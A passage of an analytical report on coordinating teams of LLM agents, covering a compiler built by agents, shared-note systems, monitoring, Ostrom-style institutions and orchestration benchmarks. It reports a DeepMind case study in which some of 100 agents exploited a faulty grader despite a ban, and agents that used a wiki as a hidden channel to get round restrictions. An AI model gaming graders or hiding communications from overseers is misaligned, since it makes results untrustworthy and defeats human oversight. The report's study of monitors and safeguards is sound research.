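The missing stage on x86 is a failure of fidelity. Linux starts on x86 in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that mode must fit within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60, so it calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checked only whether Linux started would pass this compiler, even though Carlini had asked for one that didn't depend on other software.

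He tried hard to fix several of these defects but didn't fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features. He thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6, so a newer model might do better. The model clearly mattered, since Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program. He didn't compare the team with one that had an orchestrator, so the project shows that a team can manage this task without one, but not that it does better.

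### Sixteen agents meet the same bug

At first, the tests also kept the agents out of one another's way. If $F$ tests are failing and each of $n$ agents picks one at random, the expected number of different tests they pick is

$$F\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{F}\right)^n\right].$$

With 200 failing tests, 16 agents would choose about 15.4 different ones, and the locks would handle the rare duplicates. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent moved on to a different open-source program, such as the databases SQLite and Redis, and tried to get it to compile.

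This progress stopped at the Linux kernel, because compiling it was one giant task. With $F = 1$, the formula gives 1 however many agents there are. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes. Locks can only spread agents over the tasks available.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC as a reference. A new testing program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the randomly chosen files. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the cause by compiling some of those files with GCC instead and testing again. If a single file out of 1,000 is at fault, halving the selection each time finds it in about ten builds. Each agent had its own selection, so the agents could work on different bugs in different files.

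Some files compiled correctly on their own but failed in combination. Random selection is a poor way to find such faults, because if each file has a 5% chance of going to the agents' compiler, a given pair goes there together only once in 400 selections on average. The project also needed *delta debugging*, which systematically narrows a failing combination down to the parts responsible.

Tests can coordinate a team like this only if the goal is both checkable and divisible. A goal is checkable if a program can tell whether the work is done. It is divisible if there are enough separate jobs for the agents, and each agent can finish one without waiting for the others or undoing their work. The kernel was always checkable, because it either worked or didn't, but 16 agents were of little use until he divided the goal. The faulty pairs also show why somebody must still test the whole after every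 part has passed.

Dividing the goal this way required a compiler that already worked. A team building something new usually has no such reference and must find another way to test one part while the rest is missing. Carlini, rather than the agents, came up with the comparison and wrote it.

### Building on one another's progress

A list of failing tests shows agents what remains to be done but little of what other agents have learned. Mao and Mirhoseini (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, address this with DeLM, a system developed at Stanford that has a queue of subtasks and a shared store of short notes.

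An initial step splits the task into subtasks and puts them in the queue. Whenever an agent is free, it takes a subtask, reads the store, does the work and summarises its findings, including any dead ends, in a note. A language model checks each note against the evidence behind it before the note enters the store, and rejects anything the evidence doesn't support. When the queue is empty, the agent that finished last decides whether to add more subtasks or write the final answer. DeLM therefore has no permanent orchestrator, but it still divides the task at the start, when an unstated limit can easily get lost.

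Mao and Mirhoseini tested DeLM on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests that check each solution. They compared it with two single-agent systems, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, and with AOrchestra, in which a main agent creates and directs sub-agents. They also built a parallel version of AOrchestra in which the main agent can run several sub-agents at once and combine their findings.

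| Method | Gemini 3 Flash: one attempt (%) | Best of four (%) | Cost ($) | Claude Opus 4.6: one attempt (%) | Best of four (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 54.7 | 75.1 | 0.26 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 0.61 |
| Claude Code | 49.3 | 66.3 | not comparable | 76.1 | 81.3 | 0.69 |
| AOrchestra | 55.2 | 73.2 | 0.24 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 0.70 |
| AOrchestra, parallel | 56.4 | 71.8 | 0.25 | 75.2 | 79.7 | 0.73 |
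| DeLM | 65.7 | 77.4 | 0.12 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 0.63 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, DeLM's success rate per attempt was 9.3 percentage points higher than the next-best method's, at about half the cost per task. According to a revised version of the paper, however, DeLM costs less per submitted solution but more per task in some settings. With the stronger Opus 4.6, its lead was only about one percentage point, and it cost slightly more than mini-SWE-agent. Mao and Mirhoseini suggest that coordination has less room to improve results when the model is already strong.

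The "best of four" columns count a problem as solved if any of four attempts passes the tests. These figures are useful only to someone who has tests that can pick out the right attempt. Without such tests, the user has to guess which attempt is right, and the figure for one attempt is the better guide.

DeLM and AOrchestra run on the same agent program, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the shared store. One pair of runs shows how that effect can arise. The task was to speed up searches in Django, a framework for building websites, and combining several search filters into one step was unsafe for certain kinds of data. In parallel AOrchestra, a sub-agent discovered the danger, but the main agent played it down as a trade-off and the run failed. In DeLM, one agent posted the danger to the shared store as a failure, and another wrote a solution that avoided it. A store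 like this might have preserved the shoe shop's ban on customer data. But Mao and Mirhoseini chose the Django example to illustrate their method, and it doesn't show how often such losses occur.

Another test gave DeLM 125 questions that each required reading several long documents. With each of four models, DeLM beat the best alternative by 3.6 to 5.7 points, though some alternatives were cheaper. The overall scores give five subject areas equal weight, but one area, academic papers, accounts for 50 of the questions. With GPT-5.4, DeLM did worse than Claude Code on academic papers (56.0% against 60.7%). Weighting every question equally reduces its lead with that model from 5.7 points to about 3.4.

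Without the check on notes, GPT-5.4's accuracy on these questions fell from 60.1% to 55.2%. But the check only establishes that a note matches its source. In one example, an agent wrote that a court had reduced the punitive damages in *Texaco v. Pennzoil* from $3 billion to $1 billion, and the checking model rejected the note because the summary the agent cited gave no amounts. Mao and Mirhoseini call the detail false, although a Texas appeals court did make that reduction in 1987. Rejecting the unsupported claim was right, but the check would also accept a false claim if the source contained it.

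The revised version leaves the checking to the agents, which publish notes as they work and each submit a solution. This removes a step, but a mistake that no agent catches can end up in several solutions. Mao and Mirhoseini selected ten long tasks from each of two benchmarks for this version, because a single agent often finishes a short task before sharing progress can help. Twenty tasks are too few to show how well the approach works in general.

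Notes in ordinary language also suit some jobs better than others. On questions that required exact counts over many entries, DeLM scored 53.3%, while RLM, a method in which a model writes code to search the text, scored 56.0%. A combination of the two scored 64.0%.

### What the tests leave out

A test suite covers only what somebody thought to test. The shoe shop's report passed every check, although the agents had used order histories that the owner had forbidden. Even if the checking agent had known about the ban, tests of the finished report would probably have missed the breach, because the ban concerns how the agents do the work.

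Carlini says the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. Like the wasp, they respond to the cue in front of them. A person who tests her own program usually remembers what the tests are for, but an agent that starts each session afresh may know little more than which tests fail. Agents can also target the test itself, and the next section describes a swarm that exploited its grader.

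People make a related mistake when they assume the job is done because the tests pass. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, says it rarely is, and worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. A compiler can pass 99% of its tests and still have a flaw that an attacker could use, because tests of correct behaviour try only a tiny share of possible inputs. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) uses a stricter measure for teams of coding agents that coordinate through a shared board. It counts changes that are merged into the program, stay there and reach users. This catches more failures than a test suite does, but later, sometimes after they have done harm.

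Tasks that depend on taste have no such test. A program can check that a fantasy game starts and doesn't crash, but not that it is worth playing. A language model could act as judge, and *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* claims that models can recognise flaws from examples alone. The agents would then work towards what the judge prefers, which may differ from what the user would enjoy.

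Work that depends on taste is also hard to divide among agents. Twenty agents could each write a good chapter and still produce a bad novel, because the tone and the hero's views change from chapter to chapter. The user can read the drafts and say which she prefers, but 16 agents can produce drafts much faster than she can read them.

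## Monitoring, group norms and correction during a task

A user who can't read drafts as fast as 16 agents write them needs someone or something to watch the agents and step in when they go off course. This could be a separate program or the agents themselves. The watcher has to know what the group is pursuing, which is hard to tell when nobody has written down an objective.

### Testing whether a group acts as one agent

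Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose counting a group as a single agent with a single goal if treating it as one correctly predicts what it will do, even after its circumstances change. The group doesn't need a leader, and none of its members has to know about the goal.

The test compares two models of the same group. The detailed model contains every agent and its own aims. The simple model replaces them with one agent that maximises one utility function. A mapping $\tau$ translates outcomes from the detailed model into the simple one, and a mapping $\omega$ translates changes of circumstances. The simple model passes if, for every change $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

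$$P_{\text{detailed}}\bigl(\tau(V);\, y\bigr) = P_{\text{simple}}\bigl(V^*;\, \omega(y)\bigr),$$

where $V$ and $V^*$ are what happens in the detailed and the simple model. If one model allows several outcomes, the other must allow the same ones.

The changes are essential because a single observation fits many goals. The conference agents that booked a hall for 600 might have wanted a large event or found no smaller hall free. If they still book the big hall when smaller ones are available, the first explanation becomes more likely. Indifference between all outcomes is a "goal" that fits any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two situations.

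A shared payoff isn't enough to pass the test. Suppose two agents each save their work in an old or a new file format. The user gains 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick the new format. Two separate agents can get stuck with the old one, because the payoff drops to zero if either switches alone. The detailed model therefore allows two stable outcomes and the simple model only one, so the pair fails. The pair would pass if each agent assumed the other would adapt, because both would then pick the new format.

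A group can also have a goal that none of its members has. In *actor-critic* learning, the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict the reward accurately. Neither aims to maximise the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises it. A monitor that inspected only each agent's goal would miss the goal of the group.

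They also applied the test to a simulation of five countries, whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much their country pollutes. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median voter decided, this method reduced the prediction error by 88.6% compared with assuming that nothing had changed. It increased the error by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided, which makes sense because a country run by a different person each time has no stable goal to find. The best result, a reduction of 95.0%, came from the VCG mechanism described earlier, but it is less informative because that mechanism maximises the citizens' total utility by design.

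Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the test on groups of language-model agents but have not done so. The test would probably suit a rehearsal better than a live task, because the tester has to keep changing the circumstances and watching how the group responds. It also measures only coherence. A group that reliably fills the largest hall in town would pass even if the user wanted something else, so somebody still has to compare the goal the test reveals with what the user asked for.

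### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind was studying how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics when the agents began to cheat. It published the results in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises them in his newsletter, *Import AI 472* (2026).

The 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 formal conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems. An automatic grader checked each proof. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, where the system added every accepted proof. Their prompt included a warning that the system would detect any attempt to get round the grader and give them no credit.

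In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, a way to exploit it spread through the shared library and later through private messages, and the grader accepted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

| Group | Share of agents (%) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
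| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then used it too |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat, and audited proofs, warned others, boycotted the task or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs without noticing |

Of all the agents, 14% cheated. Of the 38 that knew about the flaw, 24 objected, but the group's official score was still perfect. The grader served as the system objective, as the test suite did for Carlini's compiler, and cheating by 14 agents was enough to make the score an unreliable measure of what the researchers wanted.

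The competition's rules favoured agents that cheated. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the first agent to submit an accepted solution to a problem claimed it permanently, so honest agents lost problems to agents that had done a fraction of the work. Some agents that turned to cheating also saw false proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the threat in their prompt was a bluff. They had good evidence for this, because only the faulty grader enforced the threat.

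The agents that objected tried nearly everything available to them. An agent called prover-beta audited the library, privately warned three other agents and announced in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until somebody restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had used the flaw, proposed repairs to the grader.

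None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over. They also could not dispute a result, remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it, so their warnings could work only if the cheats chose to stop.

A simple outside program that tracked how quickly proofs were accepted could have caught the problem sooner, without analysing the proofs themselves. The agents needed about a minute and a half per problem in the honest phase, then less than 50 seconds afterwards, even though the remaining problems were probably the hardest.

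The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But this is a case study of one model in one environment, with no comparison group in which the objectors had real powers. Prover-phi also guessed that the problems were a test of the agents' alignment. If other agents suspected the same, they may have objected more readily than they would in ordinary work.

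### What agents could learn from fisheries

DeepMind argues that patching graders can't keep up with fast and persistent cheating. It proposes giving the agents institutions of their own, including *graduated sanctions* (penalties that grow with the offence) and *collective-choice rules* (rules the agents can help to change). The proposal draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on commons, which are resources that many people share, such as fisheries and forests.

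Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource but took less when they could simply talk to each other. Her research contradicted the ecologist Garrett Hardin's view, which her *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* recalls, that users of a commons were trapped into overusing it. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world also challenged the assumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

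Ostrom identified eight features of long-lasting institutions. The table compares the DeepMind run with five of them, as listed in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*.

| Principle | What it requires | The DeepMind agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everybody knows what the resource is and who may use it | Had a fixed membership and a single library |
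| Benefits in proportion to costs | Users' gains match what they put in | Could take a problem with almost no work by cheating |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Could propose changes but not adopt any |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | Could all read the accepted proofs |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties fit the seriousness of the offence | Faced one severe threat that nobody carried out |

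The comparison fits what went wrong quite well. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found good empirical support for the principles. But those studies were of human communities, which differ from the DeepMind agents in ways that matter for the remedies.

Villagers who share a fishery may depend on it for decades, so a small fine or a neighbour's disapproval affects how they behave next season. In the DeepMind run, which took less than an hour and a half, a warning followed by increasing penalties could easily have come too late. Losing credit may also have no effect on an agent unless it was trained or instructed to avoid losing it. Sanctions that remove an ability are more dependable because they don't depend on the agent responding to a penalty. If the system removes a false proof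 from the library, reopens the problem and blocks the agent from submitting more, the cheating stops spreading.

Agents could also misuse such powers. Only one agent could get credit for each problem, so an agent could gain by having a rival's valid proof removed. A fair system would need an arbiter that isn't competing, and perhaps a penalty for repeated false accusations.

Collective choice has a similar weakness. A vote among the 38 agents that knew about the flaw would presumably have gone 24 to 14 against using it, but the agents could also have voted to allow it. Anthropic's sellers agreed unanimously to keep prices high. Agents should therefore be able to change how they enforce the user's limits but not the limits themselves.

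One rule they might usefully adopt is random peer audits. Suppose that every agent asked to examine a false proof would object with the same probability as the informed agents did, $24/38$, and that the auditors decide independently. With $r$ auditors, the chance that at least one objects is

$$1 - \left(\frac{14}{38}\right)^r,$$

or about 95% with three auditors. The real figure could well be lower, since agents that run on the same model tend to miss the same things. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers mostly approved whatever passed the existing tests. An audit of this kind would also have to ask whether the proof is genuine, because the grader has already said that it passes.

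DeepMind also recommends giving agents open channels that people can monitor. The Indian Express (2026) quotes the paper's argument that agents without a legitimate channel will set up hidden ones. Clark describes one such case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were found to have written 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and ways round their restrictions.

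This is a good reason to expect hidden channels, but it doesn't prove that open ones prevent cheating. DeepMind's agents had three open channels and used two of them to spread the trick. Openness helped by letting other agents see what was happening, and it would have helped more if a person had been reading the complaints.

### A controller outside the conversation

Liss and colleagues went the other way and gave all the power to a program outside the conversation between the financial firm's website assistant and the simulated visitor. This controller, called the Experience Orchestrator, has four main parts:

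- A *contextual bandit*, a program that learns which option works best in which situation, chooses one of four approaches for the assistant. These are offering an adviser directly, building trust, showing savings calculations, and suggesting questions to ask.
- A *belief tracker* estimates from keywords whether the visitor wants to browse, compare, buy or get support.
- A *PID controller*, the kind of feedback mechanism behind cruise control in a car, tracks the visitor's resistance to contacting an adviser.
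- A set of *response limits* restricts the resistance score that the visitor can report next.

If $\rho_t$ is the visitor's resistance at turn $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $e_t$ is the target minus $\rho_t$, the PID controller computes

$$u_t = K_p e_t + K_i \sum_{s=0}^{t} e_s + K_d\,(e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

The terms respond to the present gap, the accumulated gap and the latest change in the gap, and the constants $K$ set their weights. In one of Liss and colleagues' examples, the target is 0.15 and resistance has moved from 0.55 to 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. The present gap contributes $-0.34$ to the correction and the accumulated gap $-0.29$, so the correction is almost twice as large as it would be if the controller used only the latest turn. If resistance doesn't change for three turns, the system switches to another approach or ends the conversation.

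Liss and colleagues simulated 60,425 visits. With the controller, 78.1% of visitors chose to contact an adviser and ended with a resistance below 0.40, compared with 46.1% when the assistant had only a system prompt. Liss and colleagues conclude that the controller substituted for the missing goal function.

The limits on the visitor's responses make this comparison hard to trust. The visitor reports its resistance as a score from 1 to 5, and the controller restricts the next score to a range based on the previous score, $r$, and the recent trend. The size of this range, $\Delta$, is between 1 and 2.

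| Trend in resistance | Lowest score allowed next | Highest score allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | $r - \Delta$, but at least 1 | $r$ |
| Rising or stuck | $r$ | $r + \Delta$, but at most 5 |
| No clear trend | $r - 1$, but at least 1 | $r + 1$, but at most 5 |

A visitor at 3 whose resistance has been falling can therefore answer 2 or 3 but not 4, even if the assistant has just said something off-putting. Since success requires a low final score, the controller influences the measure used to judge it. The rules can also hurt its result, because a visitor whose resistance is stuck can't report a lower score. The baseline had neither the limits nor the other parts, so the limits' contribution to the 32-point gap can't be determined from this comparison.

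A broader measure avoids some of this difficulty. It counts any final action that the researchers considered suitable for that type of visitor and has no resistance threshold. The controller still led on it, but by about 21 points (80.3% against 59.5%). This suggests that adapting the approach to the visitor helped, at least in the simulation. However, the baseline may have been weak. The paper describes it as a prompted language model in some places and as random in others, and a random choice would be easy to beat.

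Results for the separate types of visitor show where the main gap came from.

| Simulated visitor | Contacted an adviser without the controller (%) | With the controller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Young and impatient with anything slow | 0.6 | 69.3 |
| Sceptical and wants figures | 1.0 | 63.8 |
| Anxious saver, loyal older customer, or overwhelmed by a life change | Over 90 | 0.1 to 3.9 points higher |
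| Recently bereaved | 90.1 | 65.6 |

Nearly all the gain came from two types of visitor that almost never wanted an adviser otherwise, so it reflects the firm's aim more than the visitors'. Liss and colleagues label one conversation a conversion even though the sceptical visitor chooses the list of questions at the end. That choice may have suited the visitor, but it doesn't meet their definition of contacting an adviser. With bereaved visitors, the controller did worse even by the firm's standard, because it imposed a sales strategy where the model's usual sympathetic replies worked better.

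Liss and colleagues also report that the choice of controller variant explained 97% of the variance between factors, and infer that starting conditions hardly matter. But their analysis compared only the variants with different assumptions about how resistance changes. It left out the type of visitor, even though that moved the baseline from 0.6% to over 90%.

The largest limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that both sides of every conversation were language models. A person doesn't report a resistance score after each message, and no program can stop her from becoming more annoyed. The experiment does show how an outside controller can enforce an objective during a task. The designers supplied that objective by rewarding the bandit when a visitor contacted an adviser.

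### Peers or an outside monitor

Some peers noticed the cheating in the DeepMind run because they were reading one another's proofs and could tell that some were hollow. A monitor that examined the agents one at a time might have missed it, because the agents were supposed to study accepted proofs and borrow their methods. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that many techniques for monitoring single agents won't simply extend to groups. But most peers were busy with their own problems and noticed nothing, whereas an outside program could have tracked the group's overall progress throughout.

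The objectors understood the problem but had no power to act, whereas Liss and colleagues' controller could act on every turn but used only a few numbers as input. A designer could combine their strengths by letting any agent suspend a result. A program would then keep that result out of the shared library until a person made the final decision. A mistaken objection would cause some delay but destroy nothing. Irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, would have to be suspended before they were carried out.

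It is less obvious who should check the monitor. Ostrom's principle makes monitors accountable to the users of the resource, who in a fishery are also the people who benefit from it. In DeepMind's experiment, the agents used the library, but the researchers wanted the theorems. Monitors accountable only to the agents could have approved false proofs if all the agents agreed to it. An agent system therefore needs monitors that are accountable to the principal. Liss and colleagues' controller was accountable to the firm, but nobody represented the visitor's interests.

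The principal also needs a measure that the monitor can't influence. A firm could ask visitors a month later whether they were glad to have spoken to an adviser. DeepMind could have had a mathematician read a few accepted proofs. With 34 false proofs among 71, a random sample of five would miss all of them only about 3% of the time. If one proof were false, the same sample would find it only 7% of the time, and an agent that happened to be studying that proof would be more likely to catch it.

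## How much central direction helps, by type of task

Monitors and sanctions correct a group that otherwise directs itself. A designer can instead put an orchestrator in charge from the start. Several experiments have compared the two approaches, and their results depend much more on the type of task than on who is in charge.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

The broadest comparison comes from Kim and colleagues. In the current version of their study, they tested a single agent and four kinds of team (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. They used nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

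The teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator if the design called for one. Every arrangement received the same task descriptions, the same tools and about the same budget, 4,800 tokens per attempt on average. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.)

Every arrangement also had the same objective, and no team had members with different goals. The benchmark's scoring served as $G$, though the agents never received it as a reward. The study therefore shows how coordination affects agents that already share a task. It can't show how agents without a common objective would behave, or whether giving them one would help.

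The table gives the single agents' average success rate and each kind of team's difference from it, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | Single agent (% solved) | Centralised team | Decentralised team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
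| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The sixth benchmark tests command-line work. Independent agents did about as well as a single agent (35.0% against 34.4%), and centralised teams did worse (27.8%). This benchmark and the software one used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little.

Central direction added little in financial analysis, where centralised teams solved 63.1% of the tasks and decentralised teams 60.9%. Even independent agents, whose answers a program joined together, did far better than a single agent. Most of the gain over a single agent came from putting several agents on a task that splits naturally into parts. One agent can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third looks at its operations. A single agent that took these in turn didn't get far into any of them.

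Planning in Minecraft doesn't split in this way, because each step in crafting an item depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put the stone on the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary. Every kind of team performed much worse than a single agent on this benchmark, and hybrid teams had the smallest drop, at 39.1%.

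Teams also had fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, so a budget of 4,800 tokens gave it about 670 per turn. A decentralised team took 26.1 turns, which left about 180 per turn. But the budgets may not have been equal. Centralised and decentralised teams solved about the same share of tasks as single agents, yet had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which would mean that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and they did worse at planning despite that advantage.

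Across all six benchmarks, decentralised teams solved 47.7% of the tasks, single agents 46.6% and centralised teams 46.3%. Using a team instead of a single agent can matter a great deal for a particular task, but the success rates of centralised and decentralised teams differed by at most about five percentage points on the five benchmarks in the table.

The orchestrator's quality also seemed to matter less than the workers'. Kim and colleagues built centralised teams from one strong and one weak model of the same family and tested each model in both roles on web browsing. Teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers beat teams with the roles reversed by two to five percentage points in all three families. With 100 tasks per team, a gap of that size could be chance in any one family, but the direction was consistent. This would make sense if the workers do most of the difficult reading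 and the orchestrator receives only their summaries.

### Errors, and a formula that predicts little

Central direction had a clearer effect on mistakes made along the way. Kim and colleagues used the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent (set at 1). The figure was 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent agents. Independent agents probably had the highest figure because nobody checks their work.

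The 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed at 63.0% of the tasks and single agents failed at 53.4%, so the ratio of failures is

$$\frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} \approx 1.18.$$

The same ratio is 1.01 for centralised teams and 0.98 for decentralised ones. An orchestrator apparently kept more errors from spreading than a group of peers did, but its team did not finish more tasks, possibly because the orchestrator's reviews used up turns that the workers needed.

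Kim and colleagues also tried to predict success with a formula of 20 terms, covering the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. They judged it by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is the actual success rate of a combination, $\hat{y}$ the predicted rate and $\bar{y}$ the average rate. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On combinations that they had held back from the fitting, theirs scored 0.373. A much simpler formula with only the model's ability, the tools and the number of agents scored 0.360, so the measures of coordination added almost nothing.

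This is partly because each arrangement got a single value on each of those measures for all tasks. Every centralised team was given an error figure of 4.4, for example, whether it was analysing a company or crafting a wall. Such values do little more than identify which of the five arrangements a team used, so they can't show how well it coordinated on a particular task.

The formula was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on web browsing with three newer models, it ranked the hybrid team first every time, although that team never performed best.

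They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less firmly than that. In their strictest test, teams still do better on tasks where single agents also do better, but the term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents is not statistically significant ($p = 0.105$).

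The rule gave the right answer for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software and command-line tasks. It failed for office tasks, where decentralised teams improved on single agents that already solved 62.9%. The command-line tasks also show that a team may not help even when a single agent's success rate is below 45%. The rule is still a sensible first check, and it may exclude teams for more tasks over time, because these models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones can do more alone.

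### Dividing the work and directing it

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that can separate two of an orchestrator's jobs, dividing the task and directing the agents. Every setup used the same five agents and the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The setups ranged from a central program that planned the work, chose the agents and reviewed the results to AgentNet, the system described earlier that routes work without an orchestrator.

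Peng and colleagues tested systems that mixed central and decentralised control. A coordinator split the problem into pieces, then sent each piece at random, with a set probability, to either the central or the decentralised system. They tested 15 settings, some with small pieces and some with larger ones. In five of six comparisons, a setting between fully central and fully decentralised had the highest accuracy.

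Peng and colleagues warn against concluding that a mixture of central and local control works best. In some of the best "intermediate" settings, the coordinator divided the problem but then sent practically every piece to the central system or, in one case, every piece to the decentralised one. To separate the effect of dividing the problem from the effect of mixing control, the table includes only settings in which one system handled all, or practically all, of the pieces.

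| Problems | Undivided: central (%) | Undivided: decentralised (%) | Small pieces: central (%) | Small pieces: decentralised (%) | Large pieces: central (%) | Large pieces: decentralised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7 | 95.3 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 88.7 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 61.9 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 66.2 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
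| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8 | 55.4 | 63.3 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 |
| SMFR (further reasoning problems) | 24.3 | 4.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 36.5 | 29.5 |

Dividing the problem often mattered more than which system handled the pieces. On RBench-T, for example, the two systems were level on undivided problems, and both improved by at least seven points when the coordinator divided the problems. The decentralised system did better on three of the five sets when the pieces were small, and the central system did better on four when they were large, though its lead on MMLU-Pro was tiny. This may be because larger pieces leave the agents more decisions to make among themselves.

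BBH is the exception. The agents had practised on other BBH problems beforehand, and AgentNet uses that experience to route work. But practice didn't reliably help. When the agents had practised on MMLU-Pro instead, AgentNet's accuracy on undivided MMLU-Pro questions was 46% in one run and 82% in another. These are also exam-style problems with short answers, which differ from the long tasks people give to teams of agents.

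Assigning parts of a task centrally can also save time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports on coding tasks for one to five agents, who either received their parts in advance or claimed them while talking to their teammates. With parts assigned in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as the baseline. With self-claimed parts, it worked only 0.88 times as fast, so the agents lost more time to coordination than they gained by working in parallel. The 16 agents that wrote a C compiler successfully claimed their own tasks, but they had locks and plenty of failing tests to help them.

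### Agents that choose their own roles

An orchestrator may also assign each agent a role, but agents might be better at assigning roles themselves. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested four protocols (sets of rules for working together). The quality scores come from a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What an agent sees before it starts | Quality in the pilot |
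|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them, and the others work at the same time | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent chooses its own, or sits out, when its turn comes in a fixed order | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All announce what they intend to do, then decide | The others' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All decide at once | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 |

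The sequential protocol beat the shared protocol, which gives agents the most autonomy, by 44%. It also beat the coordinator, by 14% in a later test with 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% on both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The coordinator beat the shared protocol by 27% in the pilot. The sequential protocol is decentralised because no agent directs the others, but the designer has fixed one thing that the agents would otherwise have to negotiate.

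Dochkina attributes the result to the information that agents receive. An agent that sees finished work knows what is still missing, whereas intentions can change and old roles may not suit a new task. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the case against coordinators, because the agents in the coordinator protocol worked at the same time and couldn't see one another's results. Dochkina didn't test a coordinator that assigned roles one at a time after reading the work so far, and it might have done just as well.

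The 44% figure needs particular caution because it comes only from the pilot with the small model. The 14% figure comes from a better test, but it is smaller than it sounds. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and the lead of 0.875 over 0.767 amounts to less than half a point on each criterion.

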